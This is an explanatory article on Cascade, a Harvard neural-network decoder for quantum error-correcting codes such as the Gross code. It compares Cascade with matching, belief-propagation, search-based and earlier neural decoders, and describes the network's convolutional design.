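# Cascade: Harvard's neural-network decoder for quantum error correction

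## What a quantum error-correction decoder does and what Harvard reported

Cascade is a neural network that decodes quantum error-correcting codes. It takes the error signals that a quantum computer's memory produces and works out whether the stored information has flipped. Andi Gu, J. Pablo Bonilla Ataides, Mikhail Lukin and Susanne Yelin of Harvard University described it in April 2026 in *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*. They tested it in simulation, mainly on the Gross code, a compact design that holds 12 protected qubits. When one hardware operation in a thousand failed, Cascade made about one error per protected qubit in every 10¹⁰ cycles, up to about 17 times fewer than the best fast decoder. They also found a "waterfall", a range of noise levels in which errors fall faster than the usual formula predicts. From their simulations, they estimated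 that machines using the more common surface code could reach an error rate of about 10⁻⁹ with about 40% fewer qubits.

In the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gu, Bonilla Ataides and Lukin add that Cascade matches the accuracy of a near-optimal search decoder with latency three to five orders of magnitude lower. All four Harvard authors have declared ties to QuEra Computing, which makes neutral-atom quantum computers. Lukin is a co-founder, shareholder and chief scientist, Gu and Bonilla Ataides have been consultants, and Yelin's spouse is a co-founder and shareholder, according to *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* (Jin, Yelin and Gu, 2026).

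### Physical qubits, logical qubits and checks

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, and real qubits fail often. In *TCBP-JOBS*, Howe, Maurya and colleagues (2026) put the physical error rate p, the chance that a single operation fails, at around 10⁻³, and they expect useful algorithms to need 10⁻¹⁰ or lower. At 10⁻³, a program's first failure comes after about a thousand operations on average. In the Nobel Symposium lecture *Quantum error correction gets real*, Preskill (2026) says that today's machines can perform thousands of two-qubit operations, while the machines people want would perform billions or trillions. Preskill considers error correction essential to closing that gap.

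Error correction spreads the information of one logical qubit over many physical qubits in an entangled state, so that no single physical qubit holds it. Reading these data qubits directly would destroy the quantum state, so the control system measures checks, also called stabilizers. A check is a parity measurement on a small group of data qubits. An extra measurement qubit interacts with each member of the group in turn, and the control system then reads only the extra qubit. The outcome gives information about errors without revealing the stored value. Qubits can undergo bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which reverse the sign between the two parts of a superposition, so a full quantum code needs one type of check for each.

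A cycle, or round, is one complete set of check measurements. The computer repeats the cycle for as long as it holds the information. New errors keep occurring, and the check measurements themselves can be wrong, so Preskill calls for a number of repetitions proportional to the width of the code's grid.

The decoder, a program or circuit on ordinary classical hardware, receives the syndrome, a record of which checks changed between one cycle and the next. Each change is called a detection event. A flipped data qubit changes the checks around it and they stay changed, so it leaves one event at each. A misread check changes and then changes back, which leaves two events at the same place in consecutive cycles. The record gets long quickly. In *Machine Learning Approaches to Decoding Topological Quantum Codes*, Lee, Hur and colleagues (2026) count 7,200 binary entries for a surface code on a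 19 × 19 grid over 19 cycles and a final readout.

### A three-bit example

The repetition code stores 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. One check compares bits 1 and 2, and the other compares bits 2 and 3. Suppose that each bit flips with probability p and that the checks never fail. The two checks have four possible combinations of results, called syndromes, and each syndrome can come from two different patterns of bit flips.

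| Bits 1 and 2 | Bits 2 and 3 | Likelier explanation | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree | agree | no flip | all three bits flipped |
| differ | agree | bit 1 flipped | bits 2 and 3 flipped |
| differ | differ | bit 2 flipped | bits 1 and 3 flipped |
| agree | differ | bit 3 flipped | bits 1 and 2 flipped |

In the row where both checks find a difference, either bit 2 flipped alone or bits 1 and 3 flipped together. *Quantum communication and fault-tolerance* (2024) also works through this case. The first possibility has probability p(1 − p)², and the second has probability p²(1 − p). The first is therefore (1 − p)/p times as likely, or 999 times when p is 0.1%. A good decoder picks bit 2, and the computer flips it back.

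If bits 1 and 3 were the ones that flipped, that correction flips bit 2 as well, turning 000 into 111, and both checks pass again. This is a logical error, and no later check can reveal it. The code fails whenever two or three bits flip, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³. At p = 0.1%, that is about three in a million, over 300 times lower than the error rate of a single unencoded bit.

The two explanations in any row differ by a flip of all three bits, so the decoder only has to determine whether the logical value flipped. Each answer, yes or no, corresponds to exactly one error pattern in this small code but to a great many in a larger quantum code. Two error patterns that differ only by a combination of checks have the same effect on the stored information, a property called degeneracy, so the decoder doesn't need to distinguish between them. Gu and colleagues therefore train Cascade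 to predict whether the logical value flipped, not to locate the errors.

Degeneracy also changes which answer is best. Suppose that the most likely single pattern behind some syndrome has probability three in a million and implies no flip, while four other patterns, each with probability two in a million, all imply a flip. The right answer is "flip", because its total probability is eight in a million, against three in a million for "no flip". An ideal decoder therefore adds up the probabilities of all the patterns behind each answer, as Lee and colleagues set out. It still sometimes errs, because some syndromes are ambiguous. Every practical decoder approximates, because exact addition is intractable for general codes, as is the simpler task of finding the single most likely pattern. Decoding is harder still when a code has several logical qubits, because 12 of them allow 4,096 combinations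 of yes and no for bit flips alone.

### Distance, threshold and the standard formula

The code distance d is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the logical information without detection. For the repetition code it is 3, if one counts only bit flips. (A single phase flip passes both of its checks unnoticed, so it isn't yet a usable quantum code.) An ideal decoder can correct any set of up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. It takes one more than that to defeat it, and since a particular set of m independent errors has a probability of roughly pᵐ, the standard formula for the logical error rate P_L is

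P_L ∼ pᵐ, with m = ⌊(d + 1)/2⌋,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. P_L is the chance that the protected information becomes corrupted, here per logical qubit per cycle. For d = 3 the formula gives p², in line with the 3p² above. For d = 12 it gives p⁶, so that halving the physical error rate should cut logical errors by a factor of 64.

The formula assumes that the smallest fatal error sets account for most failures. Each larger set is rarer, but there can be so many more of them that together they account for most failures, which causes the waterfall.

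A single fault in the middle of a check measurement can also spread to several data qubits. The smallest undetectable set of faults, counting those anywhere in the measuring circuit, may therefore be smaller than d. The size of this set is the circuit distance. The Gross code has a code distance of 12, but Bravyi, Cross and colleagues (2023) found in *High-threshold and low-overhead fault-tolerant quantum memory* that its circuit distance is at most 10, which would lower the exponent from 6 to 5 or less.

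A bigger code also has more places where errors can occur, so growing the code helps only when p is below a threshold. Above it, extra qubits increase P_L. The threshold depends on the code, the measuring circuit and the decoder together, so a better decoder can raise it. Bravyi and colleagues give a threshold close to 1% for the surface code and 0.8% for the family that includes the Gross code. Below threshold, engineers often summarize performance by the suppression factor Λ, the factor by which P_L falls when the distance grows by two. According to Gu and colleagues, standard resource estimates take Λ to be about 10, which is the value expected for a threshold of 1% and a physical error rate of 0.1%.

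### The surface code and the Gross code

The surface code places d × d data qubits on a flat grid, with checks between them that each touch at most four neighbors. It also needs d² − 1 measurement qubits, one per check, so one logical qubit takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits. That is 17 at distance 3, 337 at distance 13, and 721 at distance 19. The code suits a flat chip because every interaction is between neighbors, but it needs many physical qubits. A hundred logical qubits at distance 19 would take more than 72,000 physical ones.

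The Gross code stores 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits (a gross is a dozen dozen) at distance 12. It is written ⟦144, 12, 12⟧, following the usual notation ⟦n, k, d⟧ for n data qubits, k logical qubits and distance d. Bravyi and colleagues at IBM introduced it as one of the "bivariate bicycle" codes. These are quantum low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, in which each check involves only a few qubits and each qubit belongs to only a few checks. The layout is a 12 by 6 grid of sites whose opposite edges join, as on a torus, and the same pattern of checks repeats at every site. Each check acts on six data qubits, some of them far away.

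Adding the 144 measurement qubits brings the total to 288, or 24 per logical qubit. Some descriptions, including the Cascade project page, mention only the 144 data qubits, so a reader comparing qubit counts has to check that both include the measurement qubits. Bravyi and colleagues calculated that at p = 0.1% these 288 qubits could preserve all 12 logical qubits for nearly a million cycles, and that the surface code would need nearly 3,000 physical qubits to do as well.

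These codes are harder to wire because their long-range connections don't fit in a single flat layer. Bravyi and colleagues showed that the connections can be split into two layers without crossings, and argue that a superconducting chip could carry one layer on its top and the other on its bottom. Wiring is less of a problem for trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines, since many of them can move their qubits around.

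### Noise models

A simulation needs a rule for where errors occur. The simplest rule puts errors only on the data qubits and assumes perfect checks, as in the three-bit example. Researchers use it for quick studies, such as Gu and colleagues' comparison of network designs at p = 8%, a rate far above the threshold of any realistic circuit.

Circuit-level noise is much harsher, because every step of every check measurement can fail as well. In the uniform version, each gate, reset, measurement and idle step fails independently with the same probability p. On real hardware, error rates differ between operations. The SI1000 model, short for "superconducting-inspired" with a 1,000-nanosecond cycle, still uses a single parameter p but scales it differently for each operation. *Resource-adaptive distributed fault tolerance with very noisy Bell pairs* (2026) lists the two models side by side.

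| Operation | Uniform circuit-level noise | SI1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-qubit gate | p | p |
| Single-qubit gate | p | p/10 |
| Ordinary idling | p | p/10 |
| Reset | p | 2p |
| Measurement | p | 5p |
| Idling during other qubits' reset or measurement | p | an extra 2p |

At p = 0.1%, the measurement error is 0.1% under uniform noise but 0.5% under SI1000, so logical error rates from the two models can't be compared. For minimum-weight perfect matching, the surface code's standard decoder, Gu and colleagues measured a suppression factor of about 5.0 under uniform noise at p = 0.2%, while Jin and colleagues measured 3.5 under SI1000 at p = 0.15%. Suppression should be stronger at lower p, but the second figure is worse, most likely because measurements in that simulation fail 0.75% of the time. Jin and colleagues' results for their own surface-code and Gross-code decoders can't be compared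 either, because they test the first under SI1000 and the second under uniform noise.

The two groups also report error rates in different units. Bravyi and colleagues give the chance per cycle of any logical error in a block of 12 logical qubits, which can be about 12 times the rate per logical qubit that Gu and colleagues use.

### Accuracy, throughput and latency

A decoder that runs alongside a quantum computer has to be accurate, keep up with the data, and answer promptly. Accuracy matters because every wrong answer is a logical error, which the designer has to make up for with a larger code. Howe and colleagues cite results for different decoders on the same code, the Gross code, under the same SI1000 noise at p = 0.1%. With a slow, very accurate search decoder, the code performs as well as surface codes of distance 13 to 15 and needs 14 to 19 times fewer physical qubits. With two faster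 decoders, it only matches distance 11, and the saving drops to a factor of about 10.

Throughput is the number of cycles the decoder can process per second. The required throughput depends on the hardware. Superconducting processors complete a cycle about every microsecond. Trapped ions and neutral atoms take about one to a few milliseconds, which gives the decoder roughly a thousand times as long to process each cycle.

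When a quantum computer is only storing data, a slow decoder just delays the result. The same is true for Clifford gates, a limited family of operations for which the control software can track pending corrections. Useful algorithms also need other gates, and some of these require the decoder's result before the computer can choose its next step. While it waits, the computer has to keep running error-correction cycles to protect its qubits, and every cycle adds more data to decode.

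Lee and colleagues calculate how the backlog grows when a decoder is too slow. Let f be the rate at which syndrome data arrive divided by the rate at which the decoder processes them, with f greater than 1. Data that took a time t to accumulate then take f × t to process. The backlog that builds up during that time is f times as large, so the next wait is f times as long. After k waits the backlog has grown by a factor of fᵏ. A decoder that needs 1.1 microseconds for a 1-microsecond cycle is only 10% too slow, but after 100 waits its backlog is nearly 14,000 times the original, and a first delay of 10 microseconds has become 0.14 seconds. After 200 waits the delay is about half an hour.

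Decoders on real superconducting hardware can have little time to spare. *Demonstrating real-time and low-latency quantum error correction with superconducting qubits* (2024) reports that a decoder on a programmable chip averaged 0.44 microseconds per cycle over 5 cycles and 0.79 microseconds per cycle over 25.

Latency is the delay between the last relevant measurement and the decoder's answer. High throughput doesn't guarantee low latency, because several processors can share the stream of measurements and keep pace with it even if each answer takes many cycles. Jin and colleagues note that resource estimates for superconducting machines typically assume a total reaction time of 10 microseconds. The decoder gets only part of that, since reading out the qubits and sending the control signal also take time. Even occasional slow answers delay every operation that depends on them.

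The Quantum Insider's *AI Decoder Could Cut Quantum Errors by Up to 17×, Study Finds* gives Cascade's speed as tens of microseconds per cycle on a modern graphics processor, for one syndrome at a time. Under the time budgets above, that is comfortable for trapped ions and neutral atoms but tens of times too slow for a superconducting chip, so the claim in the article's opening summary that Cascade is fast enough for real-time use holds only for the first two.

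## The existing decoders and where they fall short

The surface code has had good decoders for years, but the Gross code has been harder to decode. The standard surface-code method depends on a property that the Gross code lacks, and the usual substitute works poorly on quantum codes.

### Matching and union-find

Minimum-weight perfect matching (MWPM) turns decoding into a graph problem. Each place where a detection event can occur becomes a point, and each possible error becomes a line between the two points where it would trigger events. An error at the edge of the code triggers only one event, so its line runs to the boundary. Each line gets a weight, w = ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of the error, so less likely errors have larger weights. The decoder finds the set of lines with the lowest total weight that accounts for every event.

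If the second and fifth checks find a difference in a seven-bit repetition code with perfect checks between neighbors, either bits 3, 4 and 5 flipped or bits 1, 2, 6 and 7 did. At p = 0.1%, each line has a weight of 6.9, so the first explanation has a total weight of 20.7 and the second 27.6. MWPM therefore joins the two events to each other rather than to the boundaries.

With many events there are far too many pairings to try one by one, but the blossom algorithm, which Jack Edmonds published in 1965, finds the best pairing efficiently. In *Sparse Blossom* (2023), Higgott and Gidney of Google described a version that, on one processor core at p = 0.1%, decodes a distance-17 surface code in under a microsecond per cycle and a distance-29 code in 3.5 microseconds. *Beyond Blossom* (2026) reports finding matchings of the same weight up to about ten times faster, but with up to eight cores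 instead of one.

MWPM provably corrects any set of up to (d − 1)/2 errors, but it treats bit flips and phase flips as separate problems. When a single fault causes both on the same qubit, plain MWPM treats them as two independent errors. Correlated matching solves the problem once, lowers the weights of errors that tend to accompany the ones it found, and solves again. In surface-code simulations by Gu and colleagues at p = 0.2%, this raises the suppression factor Λ from about 5.0 to about 7.8. Both versions look for a single likely error pattern and ignore degeneracy.

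Union-find trades a little accuracy for speed. It uses the same graph and starts with each detection event as its own cluster. Away from the boundary, errors create events in pairs, so a cluster with an odd number of events must be incomplete, and the algorithm grows it by half a line in every direction. Clusters merge when they touch, and a cluster with an even number of events stops growing. Once no odd clusters remain, a quick final step picks a correction inside each cluster.

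Delfosse and Nickerson (2017), in *Almost-linear time decoding algorithm for topological codes*, proved that union-find also corrects any set of up to (d − 1)/2 errors, in time almost proportional to the number of qubits. It does slightly worse on larger sets because its final step accepts any correction that fits the check results. On the toric code, a surface code with its edges joined, they found a threshold of 2.6% with faulty checks, compared with 2.9% for MWPM. Lin and Lai (2025), in *Union-Intersection Union-Find for Decoding Depolarizing Errors in Topological Codes*, extended union-find to use the correlations between bit and phase flips. Their decoder made fewer logical errors than plain MWPM, but only under noise models simpler than circuit-level noise.

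### Why matching doesn't carry over to the Gross code

Matching works only if each error triggers at most two events of the same type, because a line in its graph can join only two events. In the Gross code, each data qubit belongs to three checks of each type, so a single bit flip triggers three events. Union-find has the same limitation.

Sahay, Williamson and Brown (2026), in *A matching decoder for bivariate bicycle codes*, found a partial way around this by using subsets of checks in which every error triggers an even number of events. The Gross code has six independent subsets like this, and the one they show contains 36 of the 72 checks of one type. Their decoder runs matching inside such subsets and combines the results. On some codes it fails on errors much smaller than half the distance, because each subset leaves out part of the syndrome and the code's wide checks create misleading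 shortcuts. Adding belief propagation fixes most of these failures and makes the method competitive with the best alternatives, but Sahay and colleagues didn't test it under full circuit-level noise.

### Belief propagation and the trouble with symmetry

Belief propagation (BP) doesn't need pairs, so it can run on any LDPC code. It uses a network with one node for each check and one for each possible error, and links every error to the checks it would trigger. The nodes exchange numbers along these links in rounds. A positive number means that the error probably didn't happen, a negative one that it probably did, and zero that the odds are even. Müller, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Improved belief propagation is sufficient for real-time decoding of quantum memory*, use these rules:

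- **Check to error:** take the latest numbers from the check's other errors. The message has the smallest of their sizes and the product of their signs, with the sign reversed if the check registered an event.
- **Error to check:** add w, the same weight as in matching, to the latest messages from the error's other checks.
- **Estimate for an error:** add w to the messages from all of its checks. If the total is negative, BP proposes a flip.

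BP stops when the proposed flips reproduce the syndrome. The original algorithm, which uses a more exact first rule, gives exact probabilities if the network has no loops. The networks for quantum LDPC codes have short loops, so a node's own message can come back to it as if it were new evidence.

Symmetry is a worse problem for BP. Suppose qubits a and b belong to the same two checks, and both checks register an event. Either a or b flipped, with equal probability. Flipping both triggers neither check. If that double flip is one of the code's stabilizers, the two explanations are equivalent and either correction would work, but BP still can't select one.

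| Round | Message from each check | Estimate for a | Estimate for b | Proposed flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −w | −w | −w | both |
| 2 | 0 | w | w | neither |
| 3 | −w | −w | −w | both |
| 4 | 0 | w | w | neither |

Both qubits begin by sending w to both checks. Each check registered an event, so it reverses the sign and returns −w. The estimate for each qubit is then w − w − w = −w, and BP proposes flipping both, which doesn't fit the syndrome. Each qubit's next message to a check is w plus the −w from the other check, which is zero. In round 2 the checks therefore return zeros, the estimates return to w, and BP proposes no flips, which doesn't fit either. The qubits then send w again, and the cycle repeats forever. Because a and b always get the same estimate, BP can propose zero flips or two, but never the single flip that would fit the syndrome.

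According to Müller and colleagues, stabilizers cause symmetric traps of this kind, and classical LDPC codes don't have them. The traps are larger on the Gross code, where each check acts on six qubits and flipping any three of them triggers the same events as flipping the other three.

### BP+OSD and the small errors that defeat it

The usual fix is ordered statistics decoding (OSD), which takes over when BP runs out of rounds. OSD ranks the possible errors by how reliable BP's estimates of them look. It keeps BP's decisions for a set of the more reliable ones and solves the check equations for the rest by Gaussian elimination. In the example above, OSD would keep BP's latest value for a, and the equations would give b the opposite value. Stronger versions also try changing some of the kept values and choose the lightest result.

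The combination, BP+OSD, always produces a correction that fits the syndrome. Bravyi and colleagues extended it to circuit-level noise to test the Gross code, and it became the usual benchmark. But it is slow, because the elimination time can grow with the cube of the code size. *Machine Learning Decoding of Circuit-Level Noise for Bivariate Bicycle Codes* (Blue, Avlani and colleagues, 2025) reports that BP+OSD took 68 seconds on average, and 468 seconds at worst, to decode the Gross code using both types of check at once.

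BP+OSD also fails on some very small errors. *Dealing with low-weight errors that lead BP OSD to fail* (Fregona, Löbl and colleagues, October 2026) reports an exhaustive search for them, assuming perfect checks. For the Gross code, the search covered every set of up to five bit flips. The code has distance 12, so it should be able to correct all of these. BP+OSD failed on 126 sets of three flips, no sets of four, and about 5,550 sets of five.

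The 126 smallest failures, which involve three flips each, matter most. At p = 0.01%, they give a failure probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, over two million times the contribution of five-flip failures. They also produce an error floor, a level at which the logical error rate nearly stops improving because the decoder mishandles certain simple patterns. When three-flip failures dominate, halving p cuts the logical error rate by a factor of only 8, instead of the 64 expected from the distance formula.

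Fregona and colleagues traced these failures to a larger version of the a-and-b problem. They proved that BP never converges if the network has a symmetry that swaps every qubit with another, leaves the syndrome unchanged and keeps in place at least one check that registered an event. BP gives swapped qubits the same estimate, so it always proposes an even number of flips on that check, which needs an odd number. OSD often can't recover, because BP may stop while proposing more than 30 flips for an error of three.

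They address this by breaking the symmetry inside BP. One version, Noisy BP, adds a random number no larger than 0.00001 to each message from a check. Another, Detect-Hold BP, looks for a check of the other type whose qubits all change their proposed value at once, then holds one of those qubits' values constant for 30 rounds. On the Gross code, both made fewer logical errors than BP+OSD and needed no OSD step, but BP+OSD did better on the three smaller codes in the comparison. It isn't yet clear how much the symmetry matters under circuit-level noise, and the uneven error rates of real hardware may weaken it.

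The team also found a numerical fault in a widely used BP+OSD program. The fault could turn messages into undefined values, so some earlier simulations at very low noise may understate BP+OSD's performance.

### Relay-BP and IBM's case for it

IBM's Relay-BP, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2025, also breaks the symmetry inside BP. It replaces the constant w for error j with a value that depends on the previous round's estimate M:

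w_j(t) = (1 − γ_j) w + γ_j M_j(t − 1).

The memory strength γ_j sets how much of the old estimate carries over. If every error has the same strength, the memory damps oscillations but leaves the estimates for a and b identical. With γ = 0.6 for a and 0.1 for b, round 1 still leaves both estimates at −w. In round 2 the checks send zeros, but the memory terms bring the estimates to −0.2w for a and 0.8w for b. BP then proposes flipping only a, and stops because this fits the syndrome.

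The full algorithm runs BP in a series of "legs". The first has a uniform memory strength, and each later leg draws new strengths at random and starts from the previous leg's estimates. After finding a set number of valid corrections, Relay-BP returns the one with the lowest weight. In a Gross-code test at p = 0.3%, passing on the estimates halved the number of logical errors compared with independent restarts, and cut the average number of rounds from 578 to 331. The best ranges of memory strength include negative values, and Müller and colleagues say they don't yet know why these matter so much.

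IBM argues that improved BP is enough for real-time decoding of a quantum memory, and the case for it is strong. Relay-BP needs no training, works on any LDPC code, and avoids the matrix operations that make OSD impractical on a chip. On the Gross code at p = 0.3%, it makes about 10 times fewer logical errors than BP+OSD, or about 100 times fewer when it decodes bit and phase flips jointly. The joint version performs about as well as plain matching on a distance-11 surface code. *Real-time decoding of the gross code memory with FPGAs* (Maurer, Bühler and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for the Gross code that runs on a programmable chip, where each node has its own circuit and the wiring stores the messages. The design averages well under a microsecond per cycle at p = 0.1%, which makes it more useful for a superconducting memory than a more accurate decoder that can't keep up. Using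 4-bit numbers is enough to match the accuracy of full-precision arithmetic.

The claim has limits, some of which IBM's researchers point out. The timings are for the version that handles bit and phase flips separately. Joint decoding can be about ten times more accurate, but the problem is larger and each round would probably take longer. The separate version already needs about half the logic cells of a very large chip to decode one error type. The tests used synthetic syndromes, and "sufficient" refers to storage, where only the average decoding time matters. During a computation, the slowest decoding times matter too. Relay-BP is also less accurate than Cascade, so whether it is "sufficient" depends on the logical error rate an algorithm needs.

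Its memory terms aren't essential for escaping the traps, either. *Dithered Belief Propagation for Real-Time Quantum Memory Decoding* (2026) reports that BP can escape without them, which is consistent with Noisy BP's success with tiny perturbations.

### Tesseract

Google's Tesseract decoder speeds up an exact but extremely slow method, whereas most decoders start from a fast method and add accuracy. *Tesseract* (Aghababaie Beni, Higgott and Shutty, 2025) treats decoding as a search for the shortest path. The search starts from an empty list of errors and adds one error at a time until the list explains the syndrome. At each step, it extends whichever list has the lowest projected total weight, which is the weight so far plus a lower bound on the weight still needed. This technique, A*, guarantees that the first complete list it selects is the lightest possible.

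The number of lists grows exponentially with the number of possible errors, so Tesseract takes shortcuts. It can drop lists in which more than two errors touch the same check result, and lists that leave many more events unexplained than the best one so far. It also stops after a fixed amount of searching. *Belief Propagation-Informed Tesseract Decoding of Quantum LDPC Codes* (2026), which uses BP to guide the search, notes that such shortcuts can discard the best answer.

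In practice, Tesseract loses little accuracy. On surface and color codes at p = 0.1% or below, it is nearly as accurate as an exact solver and runs about five times faster. Color codes are also flat, with simpler logical operations than surface codes, but they are harder to decode. On bivariate bicycle codes, Tesseract makes 10 to 100 times fewer logical errors than BP+OSD. Even an exact search would fall slightly short of ideal because, like matching, it ignores degeneracy.

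This decoder is too slow for live use. Gu and colleagues report that it takes up to a second per shot (one complete run of the simulated memory), and they couldn't evaluate it on the larger ⟦288, 12, 18⟧ code because that required too much computation. They therefore use it as a benchmark. On the surface code at p = 0.2%, it reaches a suppression factor of about 9.1, the highest of the decoders they tested.

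### Earlier neural decoders

A neural network can learn patterns from examples that a fixed rule would miss. Google DeepMind's first AlphaQubit showed this on data from a real distance-5 surface code. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) reports a suppression factor of 2.18 for AlphaQubit, against 2.04 for correlated matching. But AlphaQubit took about 24 microseconds to decode each cycle.

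*A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, AlphaQubit 2. The network keeps a running set of numbers for every check. Recurrent layers update each set as new measurements arrive, and attention layers, like those in language models, exchange information between checks across the code. A final stage estimates the probability that the logical value flipped. On a simulated distance-23 surface code under SI1000 noise at p = 0.15%, AlphaQubit 2 made about 7 errors in 10¹¹ cycles, close to the rate of the best slow decoder in the comparison.

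A smaller version of AlphaQubit 2 takes less than a microsecond per cycle, up to distance 11 on the surface code and distance 9 on the color code. At distance 11 it makes about twice as many errors as the full network, nearly 4 per million cycles, which is far too many for a long computation. The microsecond figure is for throughput, and Senior and colleagues say only that latency is below 500 microseconds. They tested AlphaQubit 2 on surface and color codes, but not on the Gross code.

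Blue and colleagues trained a network for the Gross code, with a similar mix of recurrent and attention layers. It predicts the 12 logical qubits one at a time, using its previous predictions for each new one, to avoid choosing among 4,096 combinations. On a smaller code with 72 data qubits, at p = 0.1%, BP+OSD made about 4.5 times as many logical errors as the network, although the network used both types of check and BP+OSD used only one.

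On the Gross code, the network matched BP+OSD between p = 0.3% and 0.7%, but made about seven times as many errors at 0.1%. Blue and colleagues suggest that it doesn't correct errors up to the same distance as BP+OSD. Its running time was consistent and more than ten times shorter than the average for the simplest form of BP+OSD. It may have needed only more training or a better design, since they cite two other neural decoders that beat BP+OSD on the Gross code, one of them trained on almost seven times as much data.

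In the table below, a guarantee means a proof that the decoder corrects every set of up to (d − 1)/2 errors.

| Method | Codes | Accuracy | Speed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MWPM | surface code and others with at most two events per error | moderate | fast | yes |
| Correlated MWPM | same as MWPM | good | fairly fast | for the first pass |
| Union-find | same as MWPM | slightly below MWPM | very fast | yes |
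| BP alone | any LDPC code | poor on quantum codes | very fast | none |
| BP+OSD | any LDPC code | moderate, with an error floor on some codes | slow and uneven | none |
| Relay-BP | any LDPC code | good | fast on a dedicated chip | none |
| Tesseract | any LDPC code | near-optimal | very slow | only without shortcuts |
| AlphaQubit 2 | surface and color codes | near-optimal | fast only in a reduced version for small codes | none |
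| Blue and colleagues' network | bivariate bicycle codes | good on the 72-qubit code, weak on the Gross code at low noise | moderate and steady | none |

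## Building and training the network

Like belief propagation, Cascade passes messages between neighboring parts of the code in rounds, but it learns the rules for those messages from hundreds of millions of simulated examples instead of using fixed rules. Gu and colleagues built it as a convolutional network, a design best known from image recognition, which applies the same small set of learned weights at every position.

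### The input

The input is a block of detection events from R cycles. For the surface code, it is an R × (d + 1) × (d + 1) array of zeros and ones, with one axis for time and two for position. For the Gross code, each cycle contributes two 12 by 6 grids, one for each type of check. Cascade takes in the whole block at once, so it can use later cycles to interpret earlier ones. A working quantum computer produces a continuous stream of detection events. To handle that stream, Jin and colleagues added a small recurrent network in Rapids, a decoder derived from Cascade.

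An embedding layer replaces each 0 or 1 with a list of H numbers, where H is the width of the network. At first there are only two different lists, one for "event" and one for "no event". Later layers add information about the surroundings. These lists can hold much more detail about what may have happened nearby than a BP message, which is a single number.

### The update rule

The lists then pass through L blocks, each built around a convolution. The convolution computes a new list for every check from its old list and those of its neighbors:

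h_v(l + 1) = W_self h_v(l) + Σ_u W_δ(u,v) h_u(l).

Here h_v(l) is the list at position v (one check in one cycle) after layer l, and the sum runs over the neighbors u in space and time. Each W is a matrix of learned weights, and δ(u,v) is the position of u relative to v. Every layer has its own matrices, but within a layer the matrix depends only on δ(u,v). On the surface code the neighborhood is a 3 × 3 × 3 cube, so a layer has 27 matrices however large the code is.

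Gu and colleagues chose this form because three of its properties match the codes. One is locality, meaning each layer combines only adjacent positions. A single flipped data qubit triggers events right next to it, which one layer can connect. A chain of five flips leaves events only at its two ends, so connecting them takes several layers. Each layer extends the reach by one site in every direction, and they set L to about d so that the last layers can combine evidence from the whole code. Early layers can deal with small clusters of events, leaving a simpler problem for the later ones.

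Translation equivariance means that if a pattern of events is shifted, say three sites to the right, the lists shift with it and otherwise stay the same. The network can therefore learn a pattern once and recognize it everywhere. The equivariance is exact on the torus of the Gross code but fails near the edges of the surface code, where the network fills the missing positions with zeros.

The third property is anisotropy, meaning that direction matters. In the surface code, a check's diagonal neighbors are the same type as the check, and its horizontal neighbors are the other type. Events at two diagonal neighbors suggest a single flip of the qubit between them, while events at two horizontal neighbors suggest a fault that caused both a bit flip and a phase flip. Two events at the same check in consecutive cycles suggest a misread measurement. The Cascade paper describes this last example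 the other way round, apparently by mistake. Because each direction has its own matrix, the network can treat these cases differently.

BP is local, but it applies the same rule to every neighbor, which is why it got stuck on the symmetric qubits a and b. Cascade's weights differ by direction, so it can treat a and b differently. It also predicts only the logical value, so it doesn't need to distinguish between equivalent explanations.

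Gu and colleagues expect the design to work for any code with a repeating layout, including color codes. For less regular codes, they suggest sorting the checks into classes that share weights. They tested the design only on surface codes and bivariate bicycle codes.

### Making the blocks cheaper

The computation in a convolution grows with the square of the list length, so each block shrinks the lists from H numbers to H/4 before the convolution and expands them back to H afterward. This bottleneck reduces the convolution's computation by a factor of 16. At H = 256, the 27 matrices on the surface code hold about 111,000 weights instead of 1.8 million, and the shrinking and expanding steps add only 33,000.

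Before each of these three steps, the block standardizes the numbers and applies a smooth nonlinear function, without which the whole stack of layers would amount to a single linear formula. The block then adds its result to its original input, with a scaling factor of 1/√(2L) for stability, so it only has to learn a correction to that input. This is a standard way to keep deep networks trainable.

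The Gross code allows a further saving. Two of its checks are neighbors if they share a data qubit, and one can count the neighbors directly:

- A check acts on six data qubits, and each of these belongs to two other checks of the same type. That gives 12 neighbors.
- Each of the six data qubits also belongs to three checks of the other type, which makes 18 links. Checks of different types always share an even number of qubits, so these links lead to only nine checks.
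- The check itself brings the total to 22 positions. Each can matter in the previous, current or next cycle, so a direct convolution has 22 × 3 = 66 relations, each with its own matrix.

Cascade sends the messages through the data qubits instead. Each data qubit first collects messages from its six checks at two points in time, and each check then collects messages from its six data qubits in the same way. Each step uses 12 relations, and together they cover the same neighborhood as before. Gu and colleagues call this a more than fivefold reduction, comparing the original 66 relations with the 12 in a single step. Counting both steps, the reduction is from 66 to 24. The split also makes each layer resemble a round of BP, with learned weights in place of the fixed rules. On the surface code, there are only 27 relations to begin with, too few for the split to be worthwhile.

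Standard software offers convolutions for images and volumes, but not for a torus with code-specific connections. The columns of a torus wrap around, so if they are numbered from 0 to 11, the neighbor three columns to the right of column 10 is column 1. Gu and colleagues wrote their own GPU routines, which fetch each neighbor's values during the multiplication. A simpler program would first copy all those values into one large temporary matrix.

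### From lists to probabilities

After the last block, one more convolution moves the information from the checks to the data qubits. The logical value is the parity of a particular set of data qubits, called the support of the logical operator, such as a line across the surface code. Cascade averages the lists over the support, and a small two-layer network turns the average into the probability that the logical value flipped. The network produces one such probability for the surface code and 12 for the Gross code, one per logical qubit.

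This is simpler than Blue and colleagues' method of predicting the logical qubits one after another, but 12 separate probabilities can't express correlations. For example, if two logical qubits have either both flipped or both stayed the same, with equal probability, Cascade can only report a 50% chance that each one flipped.

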